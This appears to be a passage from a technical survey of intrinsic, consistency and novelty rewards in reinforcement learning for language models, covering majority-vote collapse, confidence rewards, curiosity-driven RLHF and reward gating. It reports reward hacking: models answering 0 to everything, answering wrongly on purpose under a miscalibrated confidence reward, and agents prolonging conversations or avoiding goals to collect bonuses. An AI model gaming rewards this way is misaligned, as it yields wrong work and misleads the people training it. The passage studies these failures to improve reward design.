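Suppose the model gives one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the right answer 35 per cent of the time and other answers 25 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the first full update gives the wrong answer a weight of $0.40 \times 2.718 = 1.087$, which becomes a share of $1.087 / (1.087 + 0.60) = 0.64$ after rescaling. Repeating the step gives the following shares.

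| Updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The right answer started only five percentage points behind the most common one, but every update treats it the same as the scattered, clearly wrong answers. If the two leading shares were swapped, the same updates would raise the right answer's share to 93 per cent.

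Under two assumptions, He and colleagues prove that $p_k$ converges to 1, so that in the limit the model gives only the answer that led at the start. The majority answer must stay the same throughout, and each update must cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full update. If every update is a full one, the combined share of the other answers is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round, which is 0.37 when $\beta = 1$. They tested this on four problems separately, with 1,024 responses per vote. The majority answers began with 7 to 15 per cent of the responses and had 98.5 to 99.8 per cent after 50 steps, and none lost its lead.

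With fewer responses, the lead is less secure. If the model in the example answers only eight times and the other 25 per cent of answers are all different, the right answer wins more than 40 per cent of first votes, counting half of the ties as wins. Luck in the first few rounds can then decide which answer takes over, because the feedback still favours whichever one gets ahead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models majority-vote training as a race between the leading answers.

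The example also assumes that each round measures drift from the latest policy. If the penalty always referred to the original model, the wrong answer would settle at 64 per cent, because every update would start again from 40 per cent. But measuring drift from the original model gives little protection at the penalties that researchers use. In experiments by He and colleagues, training had no penalty by default, and when they added one with $\beta = 0.005$, collapse came only about 40 steps later. Taken literally, the formula explains why, since $e^{1/\beta}$ is then $e^{200}$, which outweighs any initial disadvantage.

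The full proof covers only the vote. For rewards based on entropy or on the probability of the answer, He et al. sketch an argument that more probable answers earn more reward, which makes them more probable still. The argument does not apply to self-certainty, which can be high for an improbable answer, and they leave self-certainty to a separate analysis.

### What happened in longer training

To test the theory, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, another small model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and evaluated it on three competition sets. Training on majority votes at first matched training on true answers and sometimes beat it. With more training, the reward from the vote kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model's answers agreed with each other more often without being right more often.

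They then varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of responses for each of five consistency rewards. Performance eventually got worse in nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. Runs that used more responses per vote collapsed sooner, even though more responses should make the vote more reliable. Runs with 32 responses collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer lasted the whole pass. In these tests, larger models also collapsed sooner than smaller ones from the same family.

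The failures followed from how each reward was computed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, while rewarding low entropy or high average log-probability produced repetitive text. Performance declined more slowly under self-certainty and majority voting, and had not collapsed within one pass.

In a further test, a small model was trained separately on each of 25 problems for 100 rounds, with average log-probability as the reward. Its most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it started with. This supports the idea that training mostly amplifies existing preferences, although the test covered only one reward and one small model.

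In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model trained on science questions was rewarded for matching the majority vote. It ended up answering 0 to unrelated questions and earning the full reward. On one question, it correctly calculated the mass of sugar as 68.4 grams in its reasoning, then gave 0 as its final answer. It still had the relevant ability, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

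*CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards agreement between a response's reasoning and its final answer on multiple-choice questions in law and medicine. A separate small model identifies which options the reasoning endorses, and the reward penalises the response if its final choice differs. It also penalises reasoning too vague to judge, since vagueness would otherwise be an easy way to avoid the check. Unlike a reward based on voting, this one is used alongside a reward for correct answers, and it works because the answer key determines which answer the reasoning and final choice should agree on. On the legal questions, 69.3 per cent of responses were consistent after training on correctness alone, and 94.1 per cent after training with both rewards. Accuracy on the final choice fell from 58.5 to 56.4 per cent, but the share of responses that were both correct and consistent rose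 from 45.0 to 54.4 per cent.

### When a wrong vote still helps

The theorem assumes that the model learns each problem in isolation, but in practice all problems share one set of parameters, so training on one affects the others. He et al. chose six problems for which the highest-rewarded answer was usually wrong and trained the model on each one separately. Each time, the model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. These two had also gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so its answers to them were probably easy to change.

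Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give a general reason why wrong votes can do little harm. A training step adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch of problems. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. What matters is whether the errors from many wrong votes push in a common direction. They compare the update from majority votes with the update from true answers and measure the sideways part of the difference, relative to the size of the correct update:

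$$R^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}$$

$B$ is the number of problems in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of them whose majority answer is wrong. $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the error and the correct contribution for one problem, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the errors and the correct contributions, respectively, line up across problems.

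Wilson and colleagues measured $\rho_g$ at about 0.022 in one model and found $\rho_e$ close to zero. If 30 per cent of votes are wrong, and errors and correct contributions are typically the same size, $R$ is then about 0.21 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.04 for 10,000. If the errors lined up as closely as the correct contributions do, $R$ would stay at or above 0.30 at any batch size. Across five models, the average update from votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, to within measurement error. Randomly reversing up to 30 per cent of the true labels also left the direction intact. Reversing the same share by a rule that marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right destroyed it.

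This explains why voting does well early on, but collapse is still a danger. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on every problem, so its errors add up. Wilson and colleagues also found that rewards favouring one kind of response everywhere, including a learned reward model and a reward for confidence, worked measurably worse than rewards based on true answers. Even the model trained on majority votes did worse on unseen problems than the model trained on true answers.

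Limiting the amount of data also helps. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each time. Performance held steady with 128 problems or fewer, but the model collapsed every time with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere, and the model did drift much less from its starting point with 32 problems than with 512. They also trained on 32 problems chosen because nearly every initial vote was wrong. The model still improved on the competition sets, but after 100 steps its votes on those 32 problems were never right.

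That distinction matters for TTRL, where the training problems are the ones that need solving. On 30 competition problems, TTRL improved two models specialised in mathematics far more than a vote among their original answers could. The larger model reached 68.1 per cent accuracy with a single answer, while a vote over 1,024 of the original model's answers reached 50.8 per cent. *From the Inside Out* (2026) used the same competition with a general model of similar size and found that agreement rose faster than it did in training with true answers, but accuracy did not rise with it. The contrast fits the survey's condition that confidence must already track correctness, although the studies' set-ups also differ.

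### Keeping the minority answers

If voting erases every answer except the leader, an obvious remedy is to add a novelty reward for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang worked out how large it must be. Suppose 15 of 16 responses agree, and each response also earns $c$ times the negative logarithm of its answer's share. The 15 earn $1 + c\ln(16/15)$ each, and the odd one earns $c \ln 16$. The odd one earns more only if $c \ln 15$ exceeds 1, which means that $c$ must be above 0.37. For groups of $G$ responses the threshold is

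$$c > \frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}$$

A weaker bonus slows the collapse without preventing it. GRPO divides scores by their spread within the group, and if the designer adds the bonus after that division, the required $c$ is two to three times as large.

Hwang and Hwang also prove that a bonus that treats all answers alike cannot change their order. In the example above, it could keep the right answer fairly common, but the wrong one would still be more common. On a small mathematics model, the bonus prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 responses was right, but it made a single response less accurate than voting alone did. Such a bonus is useful when something else, such as a verifier or a human rater, chooses among the responses. It is less useful when people see only one response, and a consistency reward would then still compete with any approval signal that favours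 a minority answer.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence in words, as a number between 0 and 1, and developers can reward it for stating that number accurately. Computing this reward requires checking whether the answer was right, so the reward is not purely intrinsic. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a reward can still teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose.

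The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$, and receives a reward of $f(c)$ if the answer is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, sets $f(c) = -(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -c^2$. If an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives the highest average reward, −0.21. If the model instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports a confidence of 0, it receives 0, the highest possible reward.

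Adding 1 for a correct answer removes the incentive to make deliberate mistakes. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right and reports it honestly earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$ and is never below the 0 for a deliberate mistake. If the designer doubles the weight of the Brier part, honest effort earns $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. The model then earns more by deliberately missing every question it would probably get wrong.

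Tan and colleagues call a scheme non-hackable if it rewards honest confidence and pays more, on average, for a better chance of being right. They prove that, in a weak form that allows ties, this holds exactly when

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad \text{for all } c, \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

where $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the limits as confidence falls to zero. The equation makes honesty the best report. The last condition says that a right answer given without any confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one, and the Brier score fails it, with $f(0) = -1$ and $g(0) = 0$. So does the version with double weight.

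Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on several sets of questions. In one set, they removed two of each question's source passages at random, so a question was harder if the missing passages were relevant. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
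| Correctness plus Brier score | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |

With the double weight, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hardest questions, as the calculation predicts. In some hackable runs the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which counts as wrong here. That could be a reasonable reply when passages are missing, but the double weight also cut accuracy to almost zero on a set of mathematics problems, while the model trained on correctness alone solved about half of the easy ones. The same reward did no noticeable harm on a second mathematics set, so a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking within a given training run. In the runs that failed, the model could gain reward from wrong answers because of the weight on a term meant to improve honesty.

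## Combining the signals in one number

The simplest way to combine the signals is to multiply the intrinsic reward by a weight and add it to the approval score. The effect of a given weight depends on how much each signal varies among the replies the agent might give, and on how often the agent collects each signal. Suppose approval scores for different replies to a prompt typically differ by 1 point and novelty scores by 10. A weight of 0.1 then gives the two signals equal influence. If the novelty scores shrink during training until they differ by only 1 point, the same weight gives novelty a tenth of the influence of approval.

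How often each reward is given matters, because a reward model usually scores a reply once, at the end, while a novelty bonus may arrive with every token. In the two datasets that Sun and colleagues used when they added curiosity to RLHF, preferred summaries average 35 tokens and preferred replies to general instructions average 282. If a fifth of the tokens each earned a bonus of 1, weighted at 0.04, the bonuses would add about 0.3 points to the summary's reward and 2.3 to the longer reply's. By the comparison formula, 2.3 points can override the preference of nine raters in ten, and the agent would earn more by writing more.

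The usual remedy is to subtract the average bonus and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the bonuses vary. The average token then adds nothing to the reward, so padding a reply no longer raises the total by itself, and the weight keeps roughly the same meaning throughout training. The drawback is that rescaling offsets any fading of the bonus, as with the one Burda and colleagues rescaled.

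Shrinking the weight on the novelty bonus by a constant factor at every update makes the bonus fade. With a factor of 0.999, the weight halves about every 693 updates and falls below 1 per cent of its starting value after 5,000. If novelty is only a way of finding behaviour that people approve of, the weight can go to zero once the agent has found it. If the designer wants varied replies for their own sake, removing the bonus allows approval training to narrow them again, so the weight has to stay above zero and the agent trains on the mixture to the end.

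### Curiosity-driven RLHF

Sun and colleagues, who worked at Baidu, wanted variety for its own sake and kept the weight fixed. In their method the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, so every new token creates a new state. A frozen reference model reads the text and turns it into a list of numbers, which a small network $\phi$ then encodes. Another small network, $f$, takes the encoded state and the policy's representation $\psi(a_t)$ of the chosen token, and predicts the encoding of the next state. The bonus for a token is

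$$b_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_t \text{ was the policy's most probable token} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(\phi(s_t), \psi(a_t)) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The small networks train on their own prediction errors, so the error falls for continuations that the policy writes often. The noisy-television problem is milder here than in a game, because $f$ receives the chosen token and the next state is the old text plus that token, so nothing random remains to be predicted. The rule about the most probable token is based on the idea that a state with one obvious continuation offers little to explore. It leaves about 20 per cent of tokens eligible for a bonus.

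The next step rescales the bonus to $\hat{b}_t = (b_t - \mu)/\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is the average bonus and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ is odd and may be a slip in the formula. Taken literally, it gives the rescaled bonuses a standard deviation of $1/\sigma$ instead of 1, so bonuses that hardly vary would come out very large. If the average covers every token, subtracting it also changes the reward for the most probable tokens. Suppose a fifth of the tokens get the same bonus and the rest get nothing. Dividing by $\sigma$ in the ordinary way then gives each surprising token 2 and each expected one −0.5, so the policy is slightly penalized for predictable words.

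The reward for each token is then

$$r_t = r_{\text{approval},t} + w\, \hat{b}_t$$

where the approval part includes the drift penalty. Sun and colleagues found that the intrinsic rewards were much larger than the approval rewards, so they set $w$ between 0.04 and 0.08, depending on the model and task.

The experiments used two sizes of Gemma and two sizes of Llama 3.2, trained on summaries of Reddit posts and on general instructions. In the table, variety is again the share of distinct word sequences in ten replies, and the score comes from the reward model.

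| Task and model | Variety, RLHF | Variety, with curiosity | Score, RLHF | Score, with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Gemma-2B | 0.213 | 0.284 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Summaries, Gemma-7B | 0.118 | 0.136 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Summaries, Llama-1B | 0.172 | 0.242 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Summaries, Llama-3B | 0.228 | 0.292 | 3.33 | 3.49 |
| Instructions, Gemma-2B | 0.169 | 0.190 | −1.01 | −0.90 |
| Instructions, Gemma-7B | 0.235 | 0.265 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
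| Instructions, Llama-1B | 0.168 | 0.183 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructions, Llama-3B | 0.181 | 0.222 | 1.35 | 1.43 |

Variety rose in all eight cases, by between 9 and 40 per cent, although all four summarising models remained less varied than they had been before RLHF. Scores changed by only −0.03 to +0.16, which means that, if the reward model is right, raters would prefer the curiosity-trained model's reply between 49 and 54 per cent of the time. By contrast, an older method, which gives whole replies a bonus for differing from one another, cut the smaller Llama's score on summaries from 1.14 to 0.80 for a small gain in variety.

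The same reward model trained the policies and produced these scores. The scores therefore show that the policies still did well on the reward model with the bonus added, but not whether people would like the replies as much. A reply that the reward model overrates scores too high in both training and testing.

Sun and colleagues also ran comparisons with other judges, but most of these measured variety. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked the more diverse of two sets of ten replies. On 50 summarising prompts per model, it chose the curiosity-trained model 58, 46, 58 and 56 per cent of the time, in the order of the table, and on instructions it did so 62 per cent of the time on average. With only 50 comparisons, a result within about 14 points of an even split could easily be chance, so the summary results alone are weak evidence. Human annotators compared sets of five replies to 25 prompts from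 each dataset and favoured the curiosity-trained version of every model, but they too judged only variety of structure and phrasing, not which replies were better.

GPT-4 judged quality in some smaller tests. On summaries by the larger Llama, it preferred the curiosity-trained model 27 times and the ordinary RLHF model 23 times. The reward model picked each model's best reply out of ten for this comparison, a method that favours the model with more varied replies. On MT-Bench, a set of questions from outside the training data, GPT-4 gave all four curiosity-trained models higher overall scores, with gains of 0.10 to 0.47 points. These scores are the best evidence that quality survived, but they aren't fully independent either. The preferences in the instruction dataset came from GPT-4's ratings, so GPT-4 was in effect checking how well the models had learned its own preferences.

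The most useful experiment for choosing a design varied how many tokens could earn the bonus. When Gemma-2B received it on every token instead of about 20 per cent, its summaries were no more varied, but the reward model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.88, slightly below ordinary RLHF. A stricter rule, which gave no bonus for the ten most probable tokens, kept the score at 0.95 and reduced variety only slightly, from 0.284 to 0.261.

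### Before or after normalisation

Many language models are now trained with GRPO, the algorithm behind Intuitor. GRPO normalises rewards within each group of replies, and a designer can add the bonus to the approval score before or after this step.

Adding the bonus before dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel its weight altogether. Suppose a reward model gives six replies the same score, and five have a novelty of 0.10 while the sixth has 0.12. The rewards then differ only because of novelty, and after the division the sixth reply gets an advantage of 2.24 and the others −0.45, whether the weight is 1 or 0.001. Scores from a reward model rarely tie exactly, but the closer they are, the more the bonus determines the advantages.

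Summing rewards before normalising them also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies judged on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one reply passes both tests and the other passes neither, the totals are 2 and 0. If the better reply passes only one, they are 1 and 0. Normalisation turns both pairs into 0.71 and −0.71, so training reinforces a reply that passes both tests no more strongly than one that passes a single test. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves more generally that GRPO cannot distinguish combinations of rewards with the same weighted total. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into code, adds that the reward with the greatest variance can dominate even when the designer gives several rewards substantial weight.

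Liu and colleagues normalise each reward separately, then add them with weights. In their example this gives 1.41 for passing both tests and 0.71 for passing one. When they trained a model for both correct mathematics and short answers, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps with the summed reward but kept improving with separate normalisation. The method has a drawback for a novelty bonus. Among the six replies, the one with a novelty of 0.12 still gets 2.24, although the weight now multiplies it. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that separate normalisation is still a form of weighting, because the signals merge before the policy updates and conflicting ones interfere with each other.

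Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply the quality score by a measure of variety between 0 and 1 instead of adding the two. They reason that a sum of signals on different scales can lead the model to favour one of them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained this way won 55.2 per cent of comparisons on a standard test of instruction following, against 48.7 per cent for the same model trained on quality alone, and its answers were more than twice as varied. The judge was GPT-4o rather than the model that supplied the training scores, which makes this a stronger test of quality.

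However, a product depends on where the quality scale has its zero, and the comparison formula fixes only the differences between scores. If two replies have quality scores of 2 and 1 and variety scores of 0.5 and 0.9, the products are 1.0 and 0.9, and the first reply wins. Adding 1 to both quality scores leaves every prediction of human preference unchanged, but the products become 1.5 and 1.8, and the second reply wins. When the quality score is negative, as some in the table are, more variety lowers the reward. Multiplication therefore suits a check that returns 0 or 1 better than an ordinary reward model.

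### Paying only under a condition

Weights often fail to set priorities even when the scales match. Liu and colleagues found that if one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model tends to pursue the easy one whatever the weights. They recommend paying the easy reward only when the important one has reached a threshold:

$$r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{important}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

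This kind of condition is called a gate. There are far more odd replies than good ones, so novelty is usually easier to earn than approval, and the advice applies directly.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, used a gate to train small models on mathematics. An answer earns a novelty bonus only if it is correct, and the bonus enters after normalisation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma} + w\, n_i$$

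Here $R_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $n_i$ is 0 for every wrong answer. For a correct answer, $n_i$ is 1 minus its similarity to the closest other correct solution, among recent solutions to the same problem and those in the current group. If all six answers in a group are correct, the first term is zero and only novelty determines which solutions training favours. If their novelty is 0.10 and 0.12, as before, the advantages at a weight of 1 are also 0.10 and 0.12, so the difference stays small. If all six are wrong, they all get zero. A wrong answer can never score higher than a correct one by being unusual.

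That leaves hard problems without any signal. For those, the method takes the partial solution that the model wrote with the least uncertainty and has the model continue from there in a later batch. The method uses confidence only to choose where to search, so the model gets no extra reward for being more confident.

Across six sets of mathematics problems, 47.1 per cent of single answers were correct with ordinary GRPO, 51.1 per cent with the gated bonus and 52.0 per cent with both changes. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 66.4 to 70.6 and then 73.2 per cent. Gains on a second model were smaller, at 1.0 and 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues then varied only the weight.

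| Weight on novelty | Single answer correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

The weight on the bonus matters even when only correct answers receive it. At a weight of 5, the model did worse than with no bonus. This may be because a large bonus teaches the model to use an unusual method that happened to succeed once, even if the familiar method is more reliable.

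Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, built a gate that depends on the group instead of the individual reply. Their agents have to find out what a user wants, for example by asking about the dates of a trip. The intrinsic reward for a turn measures how much the user's answer affected the agent's next action. To compute it, they take the next action that the agent actually produced and compare its log probability given the user's answer with its log probability when the text "No information found." replaces that answer. The advantage combines this reward with the outcome of the task:

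$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + w\, \frac{1}{1 + e^{\sigma/T}}\, A_{\text{info}}$$

The two advantages are normalised separately, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes in the group, and $T$ sets how quickly the multiplier shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. When every attempt has the same outcome, the outcome gives no direction for training, $\sigma$ is 0, and the multiplier is at its maximum of one half. When outcomes differ, the multiplier shrinks and the outcome counts for more. At the start of training, for one of the two models trained, all attempts had the same outcome in 31 to 38 per cent of groups on two of the benchmarks and in 76 per cent on the third.

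How strongly the multiplier acts as a gate depends on $T$. If one of five attempts succeeds, $\sigma$ is 0.4. With $T = 0.5$, which Kong and colleagues used on two benchmarks, the multiplier falls only from 0.50 to 0.31. With $T = 0.05$, which they used for customer-service tasks, it falls to 0.0003.

The full method averaged 0.455 on one model and 0.481 on the other across 13 measures, against 0.410 and 0.416 for the best competing training methods. Removing the gate lowered the scores to 0.400 and 0.425. Removing the outcome reward instead lowered them to 0.312 and 0.319, the second slightly below the untrained model's 0.326. Kong and colleagues also examined the tenth of turns that earned the most information reward. With the gate, 59 per cent of these were specific questions, such as a request for an order number, and 12 per cent were generic ones like "Could you tell me more?" Without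 it, the shares were 32 and 31 per cent, and conversations grew from 10.4 to 13.5 turns, so the information reward alone could teach an agent to keep people talking.

As training progressed, the intrinsic part made up a smaller share of the total, so the gate acted as a decay schedule that nobody had to set in advance. But the formula lets the gate reopen once an agent succeeds at a task on every attempt, because $\sigma$ is 0 again. The information reward then returns to full strength, although the agent has nothing left to learn there. Because the gate depends on whether outcomes differ and not on whether any of them is good, it also opens fully when every attempt fails, which is exactly when ExTra gives no reward.

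### Charging for repetition

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalized the agent whenever an observation repeated one from earlier in the same episode, instead of rewarding it for new observations. They tested this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In ALFWorld, every impossible action returns the message "Nothing happens," so the agent is penalized for every such message after the first in an episode, whichever action caused it.

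An agent cannot accumulate reward this way, because the best it can do is avoid the penalty. Watching television static would avoid the penalty, since the frames never repeat, but it would add no reward, so the agent would have no reason to prefer it to finishing the task. However, the penalty also applies to some sensible repetition, such as going back to check a cupboard whose contents have not changed.

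Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with the same settings, but applied the penalty to only one. That copy completed 57.8 per cent of household tasks, against 39.1 per cent for the other. In rooms absent from training, it completed 52.3 per cent, against 34.4 per cent. The share of repeated observations fell from 59 to 37 per cent in familiar rooms. Each version was run only once, but the gap is large. After 300 steps, the agent with the penalty completed 94.0 per cent of household tasks and 78.3 per cent of shopping tasks, compared with published results of 90.6 and 67.1 per cent for the best earlier method.

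The results depended heavily on the size of the penalty. Subtracting 1/40 of the success reward for each repeated step worked, 1/100 made no difference, and 1/10 made training unstable. This is less surprising when the penalties are added up. An agent that repeats itself on 30 of its 50 steps would lose 0.75 of the success reward at 1/40, 0.3 at 1/100, and three times the reward at 1/10.

### A gate for approval

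The gates above depend on an outcome that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the key or a function passes its tests. Approval rarely comes with such a check, and training produces far too many replies for people to judge each one before the agent receives its bonus.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses the reward model itself as the check. The method, called MoDA, asks one model to answer each prompt in six numbered roles and rewards each reply for its distance from the closest of the other five. It pays this reward only if the reply's score reaches a threshold, which it sets separately for each prompt from five replies by the starting model:

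$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

Here $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the lowest, highest and average scores of those five replies. If the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 2. A reply that scores below the starting model's average can still earn the bonus, although a separate quality reward favours higher scores. Setting the threshold separately for each prompt makes sense because a score of 2 may be good for one prompt and poor for another.

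MoDA also needs penalties for excessive length, replying in the wrong language and faulty formatting, which are easy ways to make replies look different. Designers can write such penalties only for tricks that somebody has already thought of. With these penalties, MoDA scored 0.482 on a measure of variety in meaning, compared with 0.274 for the strongest competing method, and it raised the model's average on seven general tests by 10.3 percentage points over the starting model. Most of those tests have answer keys, so the result shows that the model kept its abilities, but it is much weaker evidence of whether people would like its open-ended replies.

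Using a reward model's score to determine which replies can earn the novelty bonus excludes unusual replies that score poorly but admits those that the model overrates. The model's scores are least reliable for unusual replies, which also earn the largest bonus. In mathematics, by contrast, checking an answer against a key is equally reliable however unusual the reasoning is.

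## Why the best policy for the sum can ignore the human

A gate that relies on a reward model inherits the model's mistakes, but a better reward model would solve only part of the problem. Suppose that the approval signal scores every behaviour exactly as the people training the agent would, and that training always finds the policy with the highest total reward. Those people may still reject that policy, because the total also includes the intrinsic reward, which can outweigh the approval lost in pursuing it.

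When the agent makes a single choice, one addition is enough to check for this, as with the tutor's patient explanation and odd question. Agents that act over many steps are harder to check, because a bonus too small to matter in one step can outweigh a large reward if the agent collects it for long enough.

### A goal that ends the bonus

Suppose that people approve of one thing, reaching a goal ten steps away, which pays 10 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal is worth $10 \times 0.99^{10} = 9.04$ to an agent that is about to set out. The agent starts in a side state that pays an intrinsic bonus $b$ for every step it spends there. If it stays one step longer, it gains $b$ and postpones the goal by a step, which costs 1 per cent of 9.04. Staying is therefore better whenever

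$$b > (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k} R = 0.01 \times 9.04 \approx 0.09$$

where $R$ is the reward at the goal and $k$ is the number of steps to reach it. If the bonus is constant, the agent faces the same comparison at every step and gets the same answer, so it never leaves. A bonus of 0.10 a step, collected for ever, is worth $0.10/0.01 = 10$. The goal pays a hundred times as much as one step of the bonus, and the approval signal reports this correctly, yet the best policy for the sum never goes there. With a bonus of 0.08 the agent sets out at once, exactly as it would with no bonus.

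Suppose the bonus now fades with the number of visits $N$, as $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. It begins at more than five times the threshold, but falls to 0.091 on the thirtieth visit and 0.090 on the thirty-first, which is just below the threshold. The agent stays for 30 steps and then goes to the goal, so the fading bonus delays the behaviour that people want instead of replacing it, as a constant bonus does. If the count carries over from one episode to the next, the agent makes this detour only once and afterwards heads straight for the goal.

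The distinction depends on whether the count restarts with every episode. If it does, as in RIDE, the agent takes the 30-step detour every time. For as long as the bonus is in place, its expected approval at the start of an episode is $9.04 \times 0.99^{30} = 6.69$, about a quarter less than without the detour.

The discount factor matters even more.

| Discount factor | Value of the goal at the start | Constant bonus that holds the agent for ever | Steps for which the fading bonus holds it |
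|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.49 | above 0.349 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.04 | above 0.090 | 30 |
| 0.999 | 9.90 | above 0.0099 | 2,550 |

Designers raise the discount factor so that an agent will work towards distant rewards. This also reduces how much reward the agent loses with each step of delay, so a smaller bonus is enough to keep it from leaving. With no discounting and no time limit, even the fading bonus would keep it there forever, because $1/\sqrt{N}$ summed over all visits has no upper limit. A time limit helps. If the episode lasts 100 steps and the agent knows it, the best policy with a constant bonus of 0.10 is to stay for 90 steps and then leave, so people get the goal, but as late as possible.

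Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, observed this kind of trap in a trained agent. In the Mountain Car environment, a car in a valley loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a flag on one slope, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. The engine is too weak to climb directly, so the car must first gather speed by going up the opposite slope. They added a bonus for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley. Early in training, the car climbed further than it did without the bonus, but it eventually learned to avoid the flag, where the bonus would have stopped. The bonus was a designer's hint about the task, not a novelty reward, but it has the same structure as the side state.

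They also tested a bonus for varied behaviour. An agent had 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 at every pull, and it received a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, the bonus reaches about 23 a step when the last ten pulls are all different, while pulling only the right lever earns 10 and no bonus. The agent kept switching between the right lever and the others. This earned a higher total but less true reward than staying with the right one. Like a state-entropy bonus, this bonus does not fade with experience.

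The side-state example is fragile partly because the agent can reach the goal only once. If the agent returned to its starting point after each success and could earn 10 every ten steps, the constant bonus would have to exceed about 0.95 a step to keep it in the side state, more than ten times as much as before. The frequency with which the agent can collect the approved reward therefore matters as much as the reward's size.

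### Paying for a step on the way

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) illustrate this point in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with an example that has three states and two actions. They measure a policy by its long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

| State | True reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the intermediate state with probability $\epsilon$, otherwise remains | Remains |
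| Intermediate | −1 | Reaches the goal | Remains |
| Goal | $M$ | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The intermediate state gives a reward of −1 but lies on the only route to the goal. Suppose $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, so that the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state. The best possible policy is to always move, which completes a cycle in about 102 steps and earns $100 - 1 = 99$, or 0.97 a step. The worst is to enter the intermediate state and stay there, which earns −1 a step.

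Adding a bonus of 2 for being in the intermediate state raises the reward for staying there to $-1 + 2 = 1$ a step. The full cycle yields $99 + 2 = 101$ over 102 steps, or 0.99 a step. The best policy for the sum is therefore to remain in the intermediate state, which lowers the agent's true reward from 0.97 a step to −1. With a bonus of 1.98, the agent would still follow the cycle, because staying would yield 0.98 a step and the cycle 0.99. When the bonus passes about 1.99, roughly one fiftieth of the reward at the goal, the agent switches from the best policy for the true reward to the worst.

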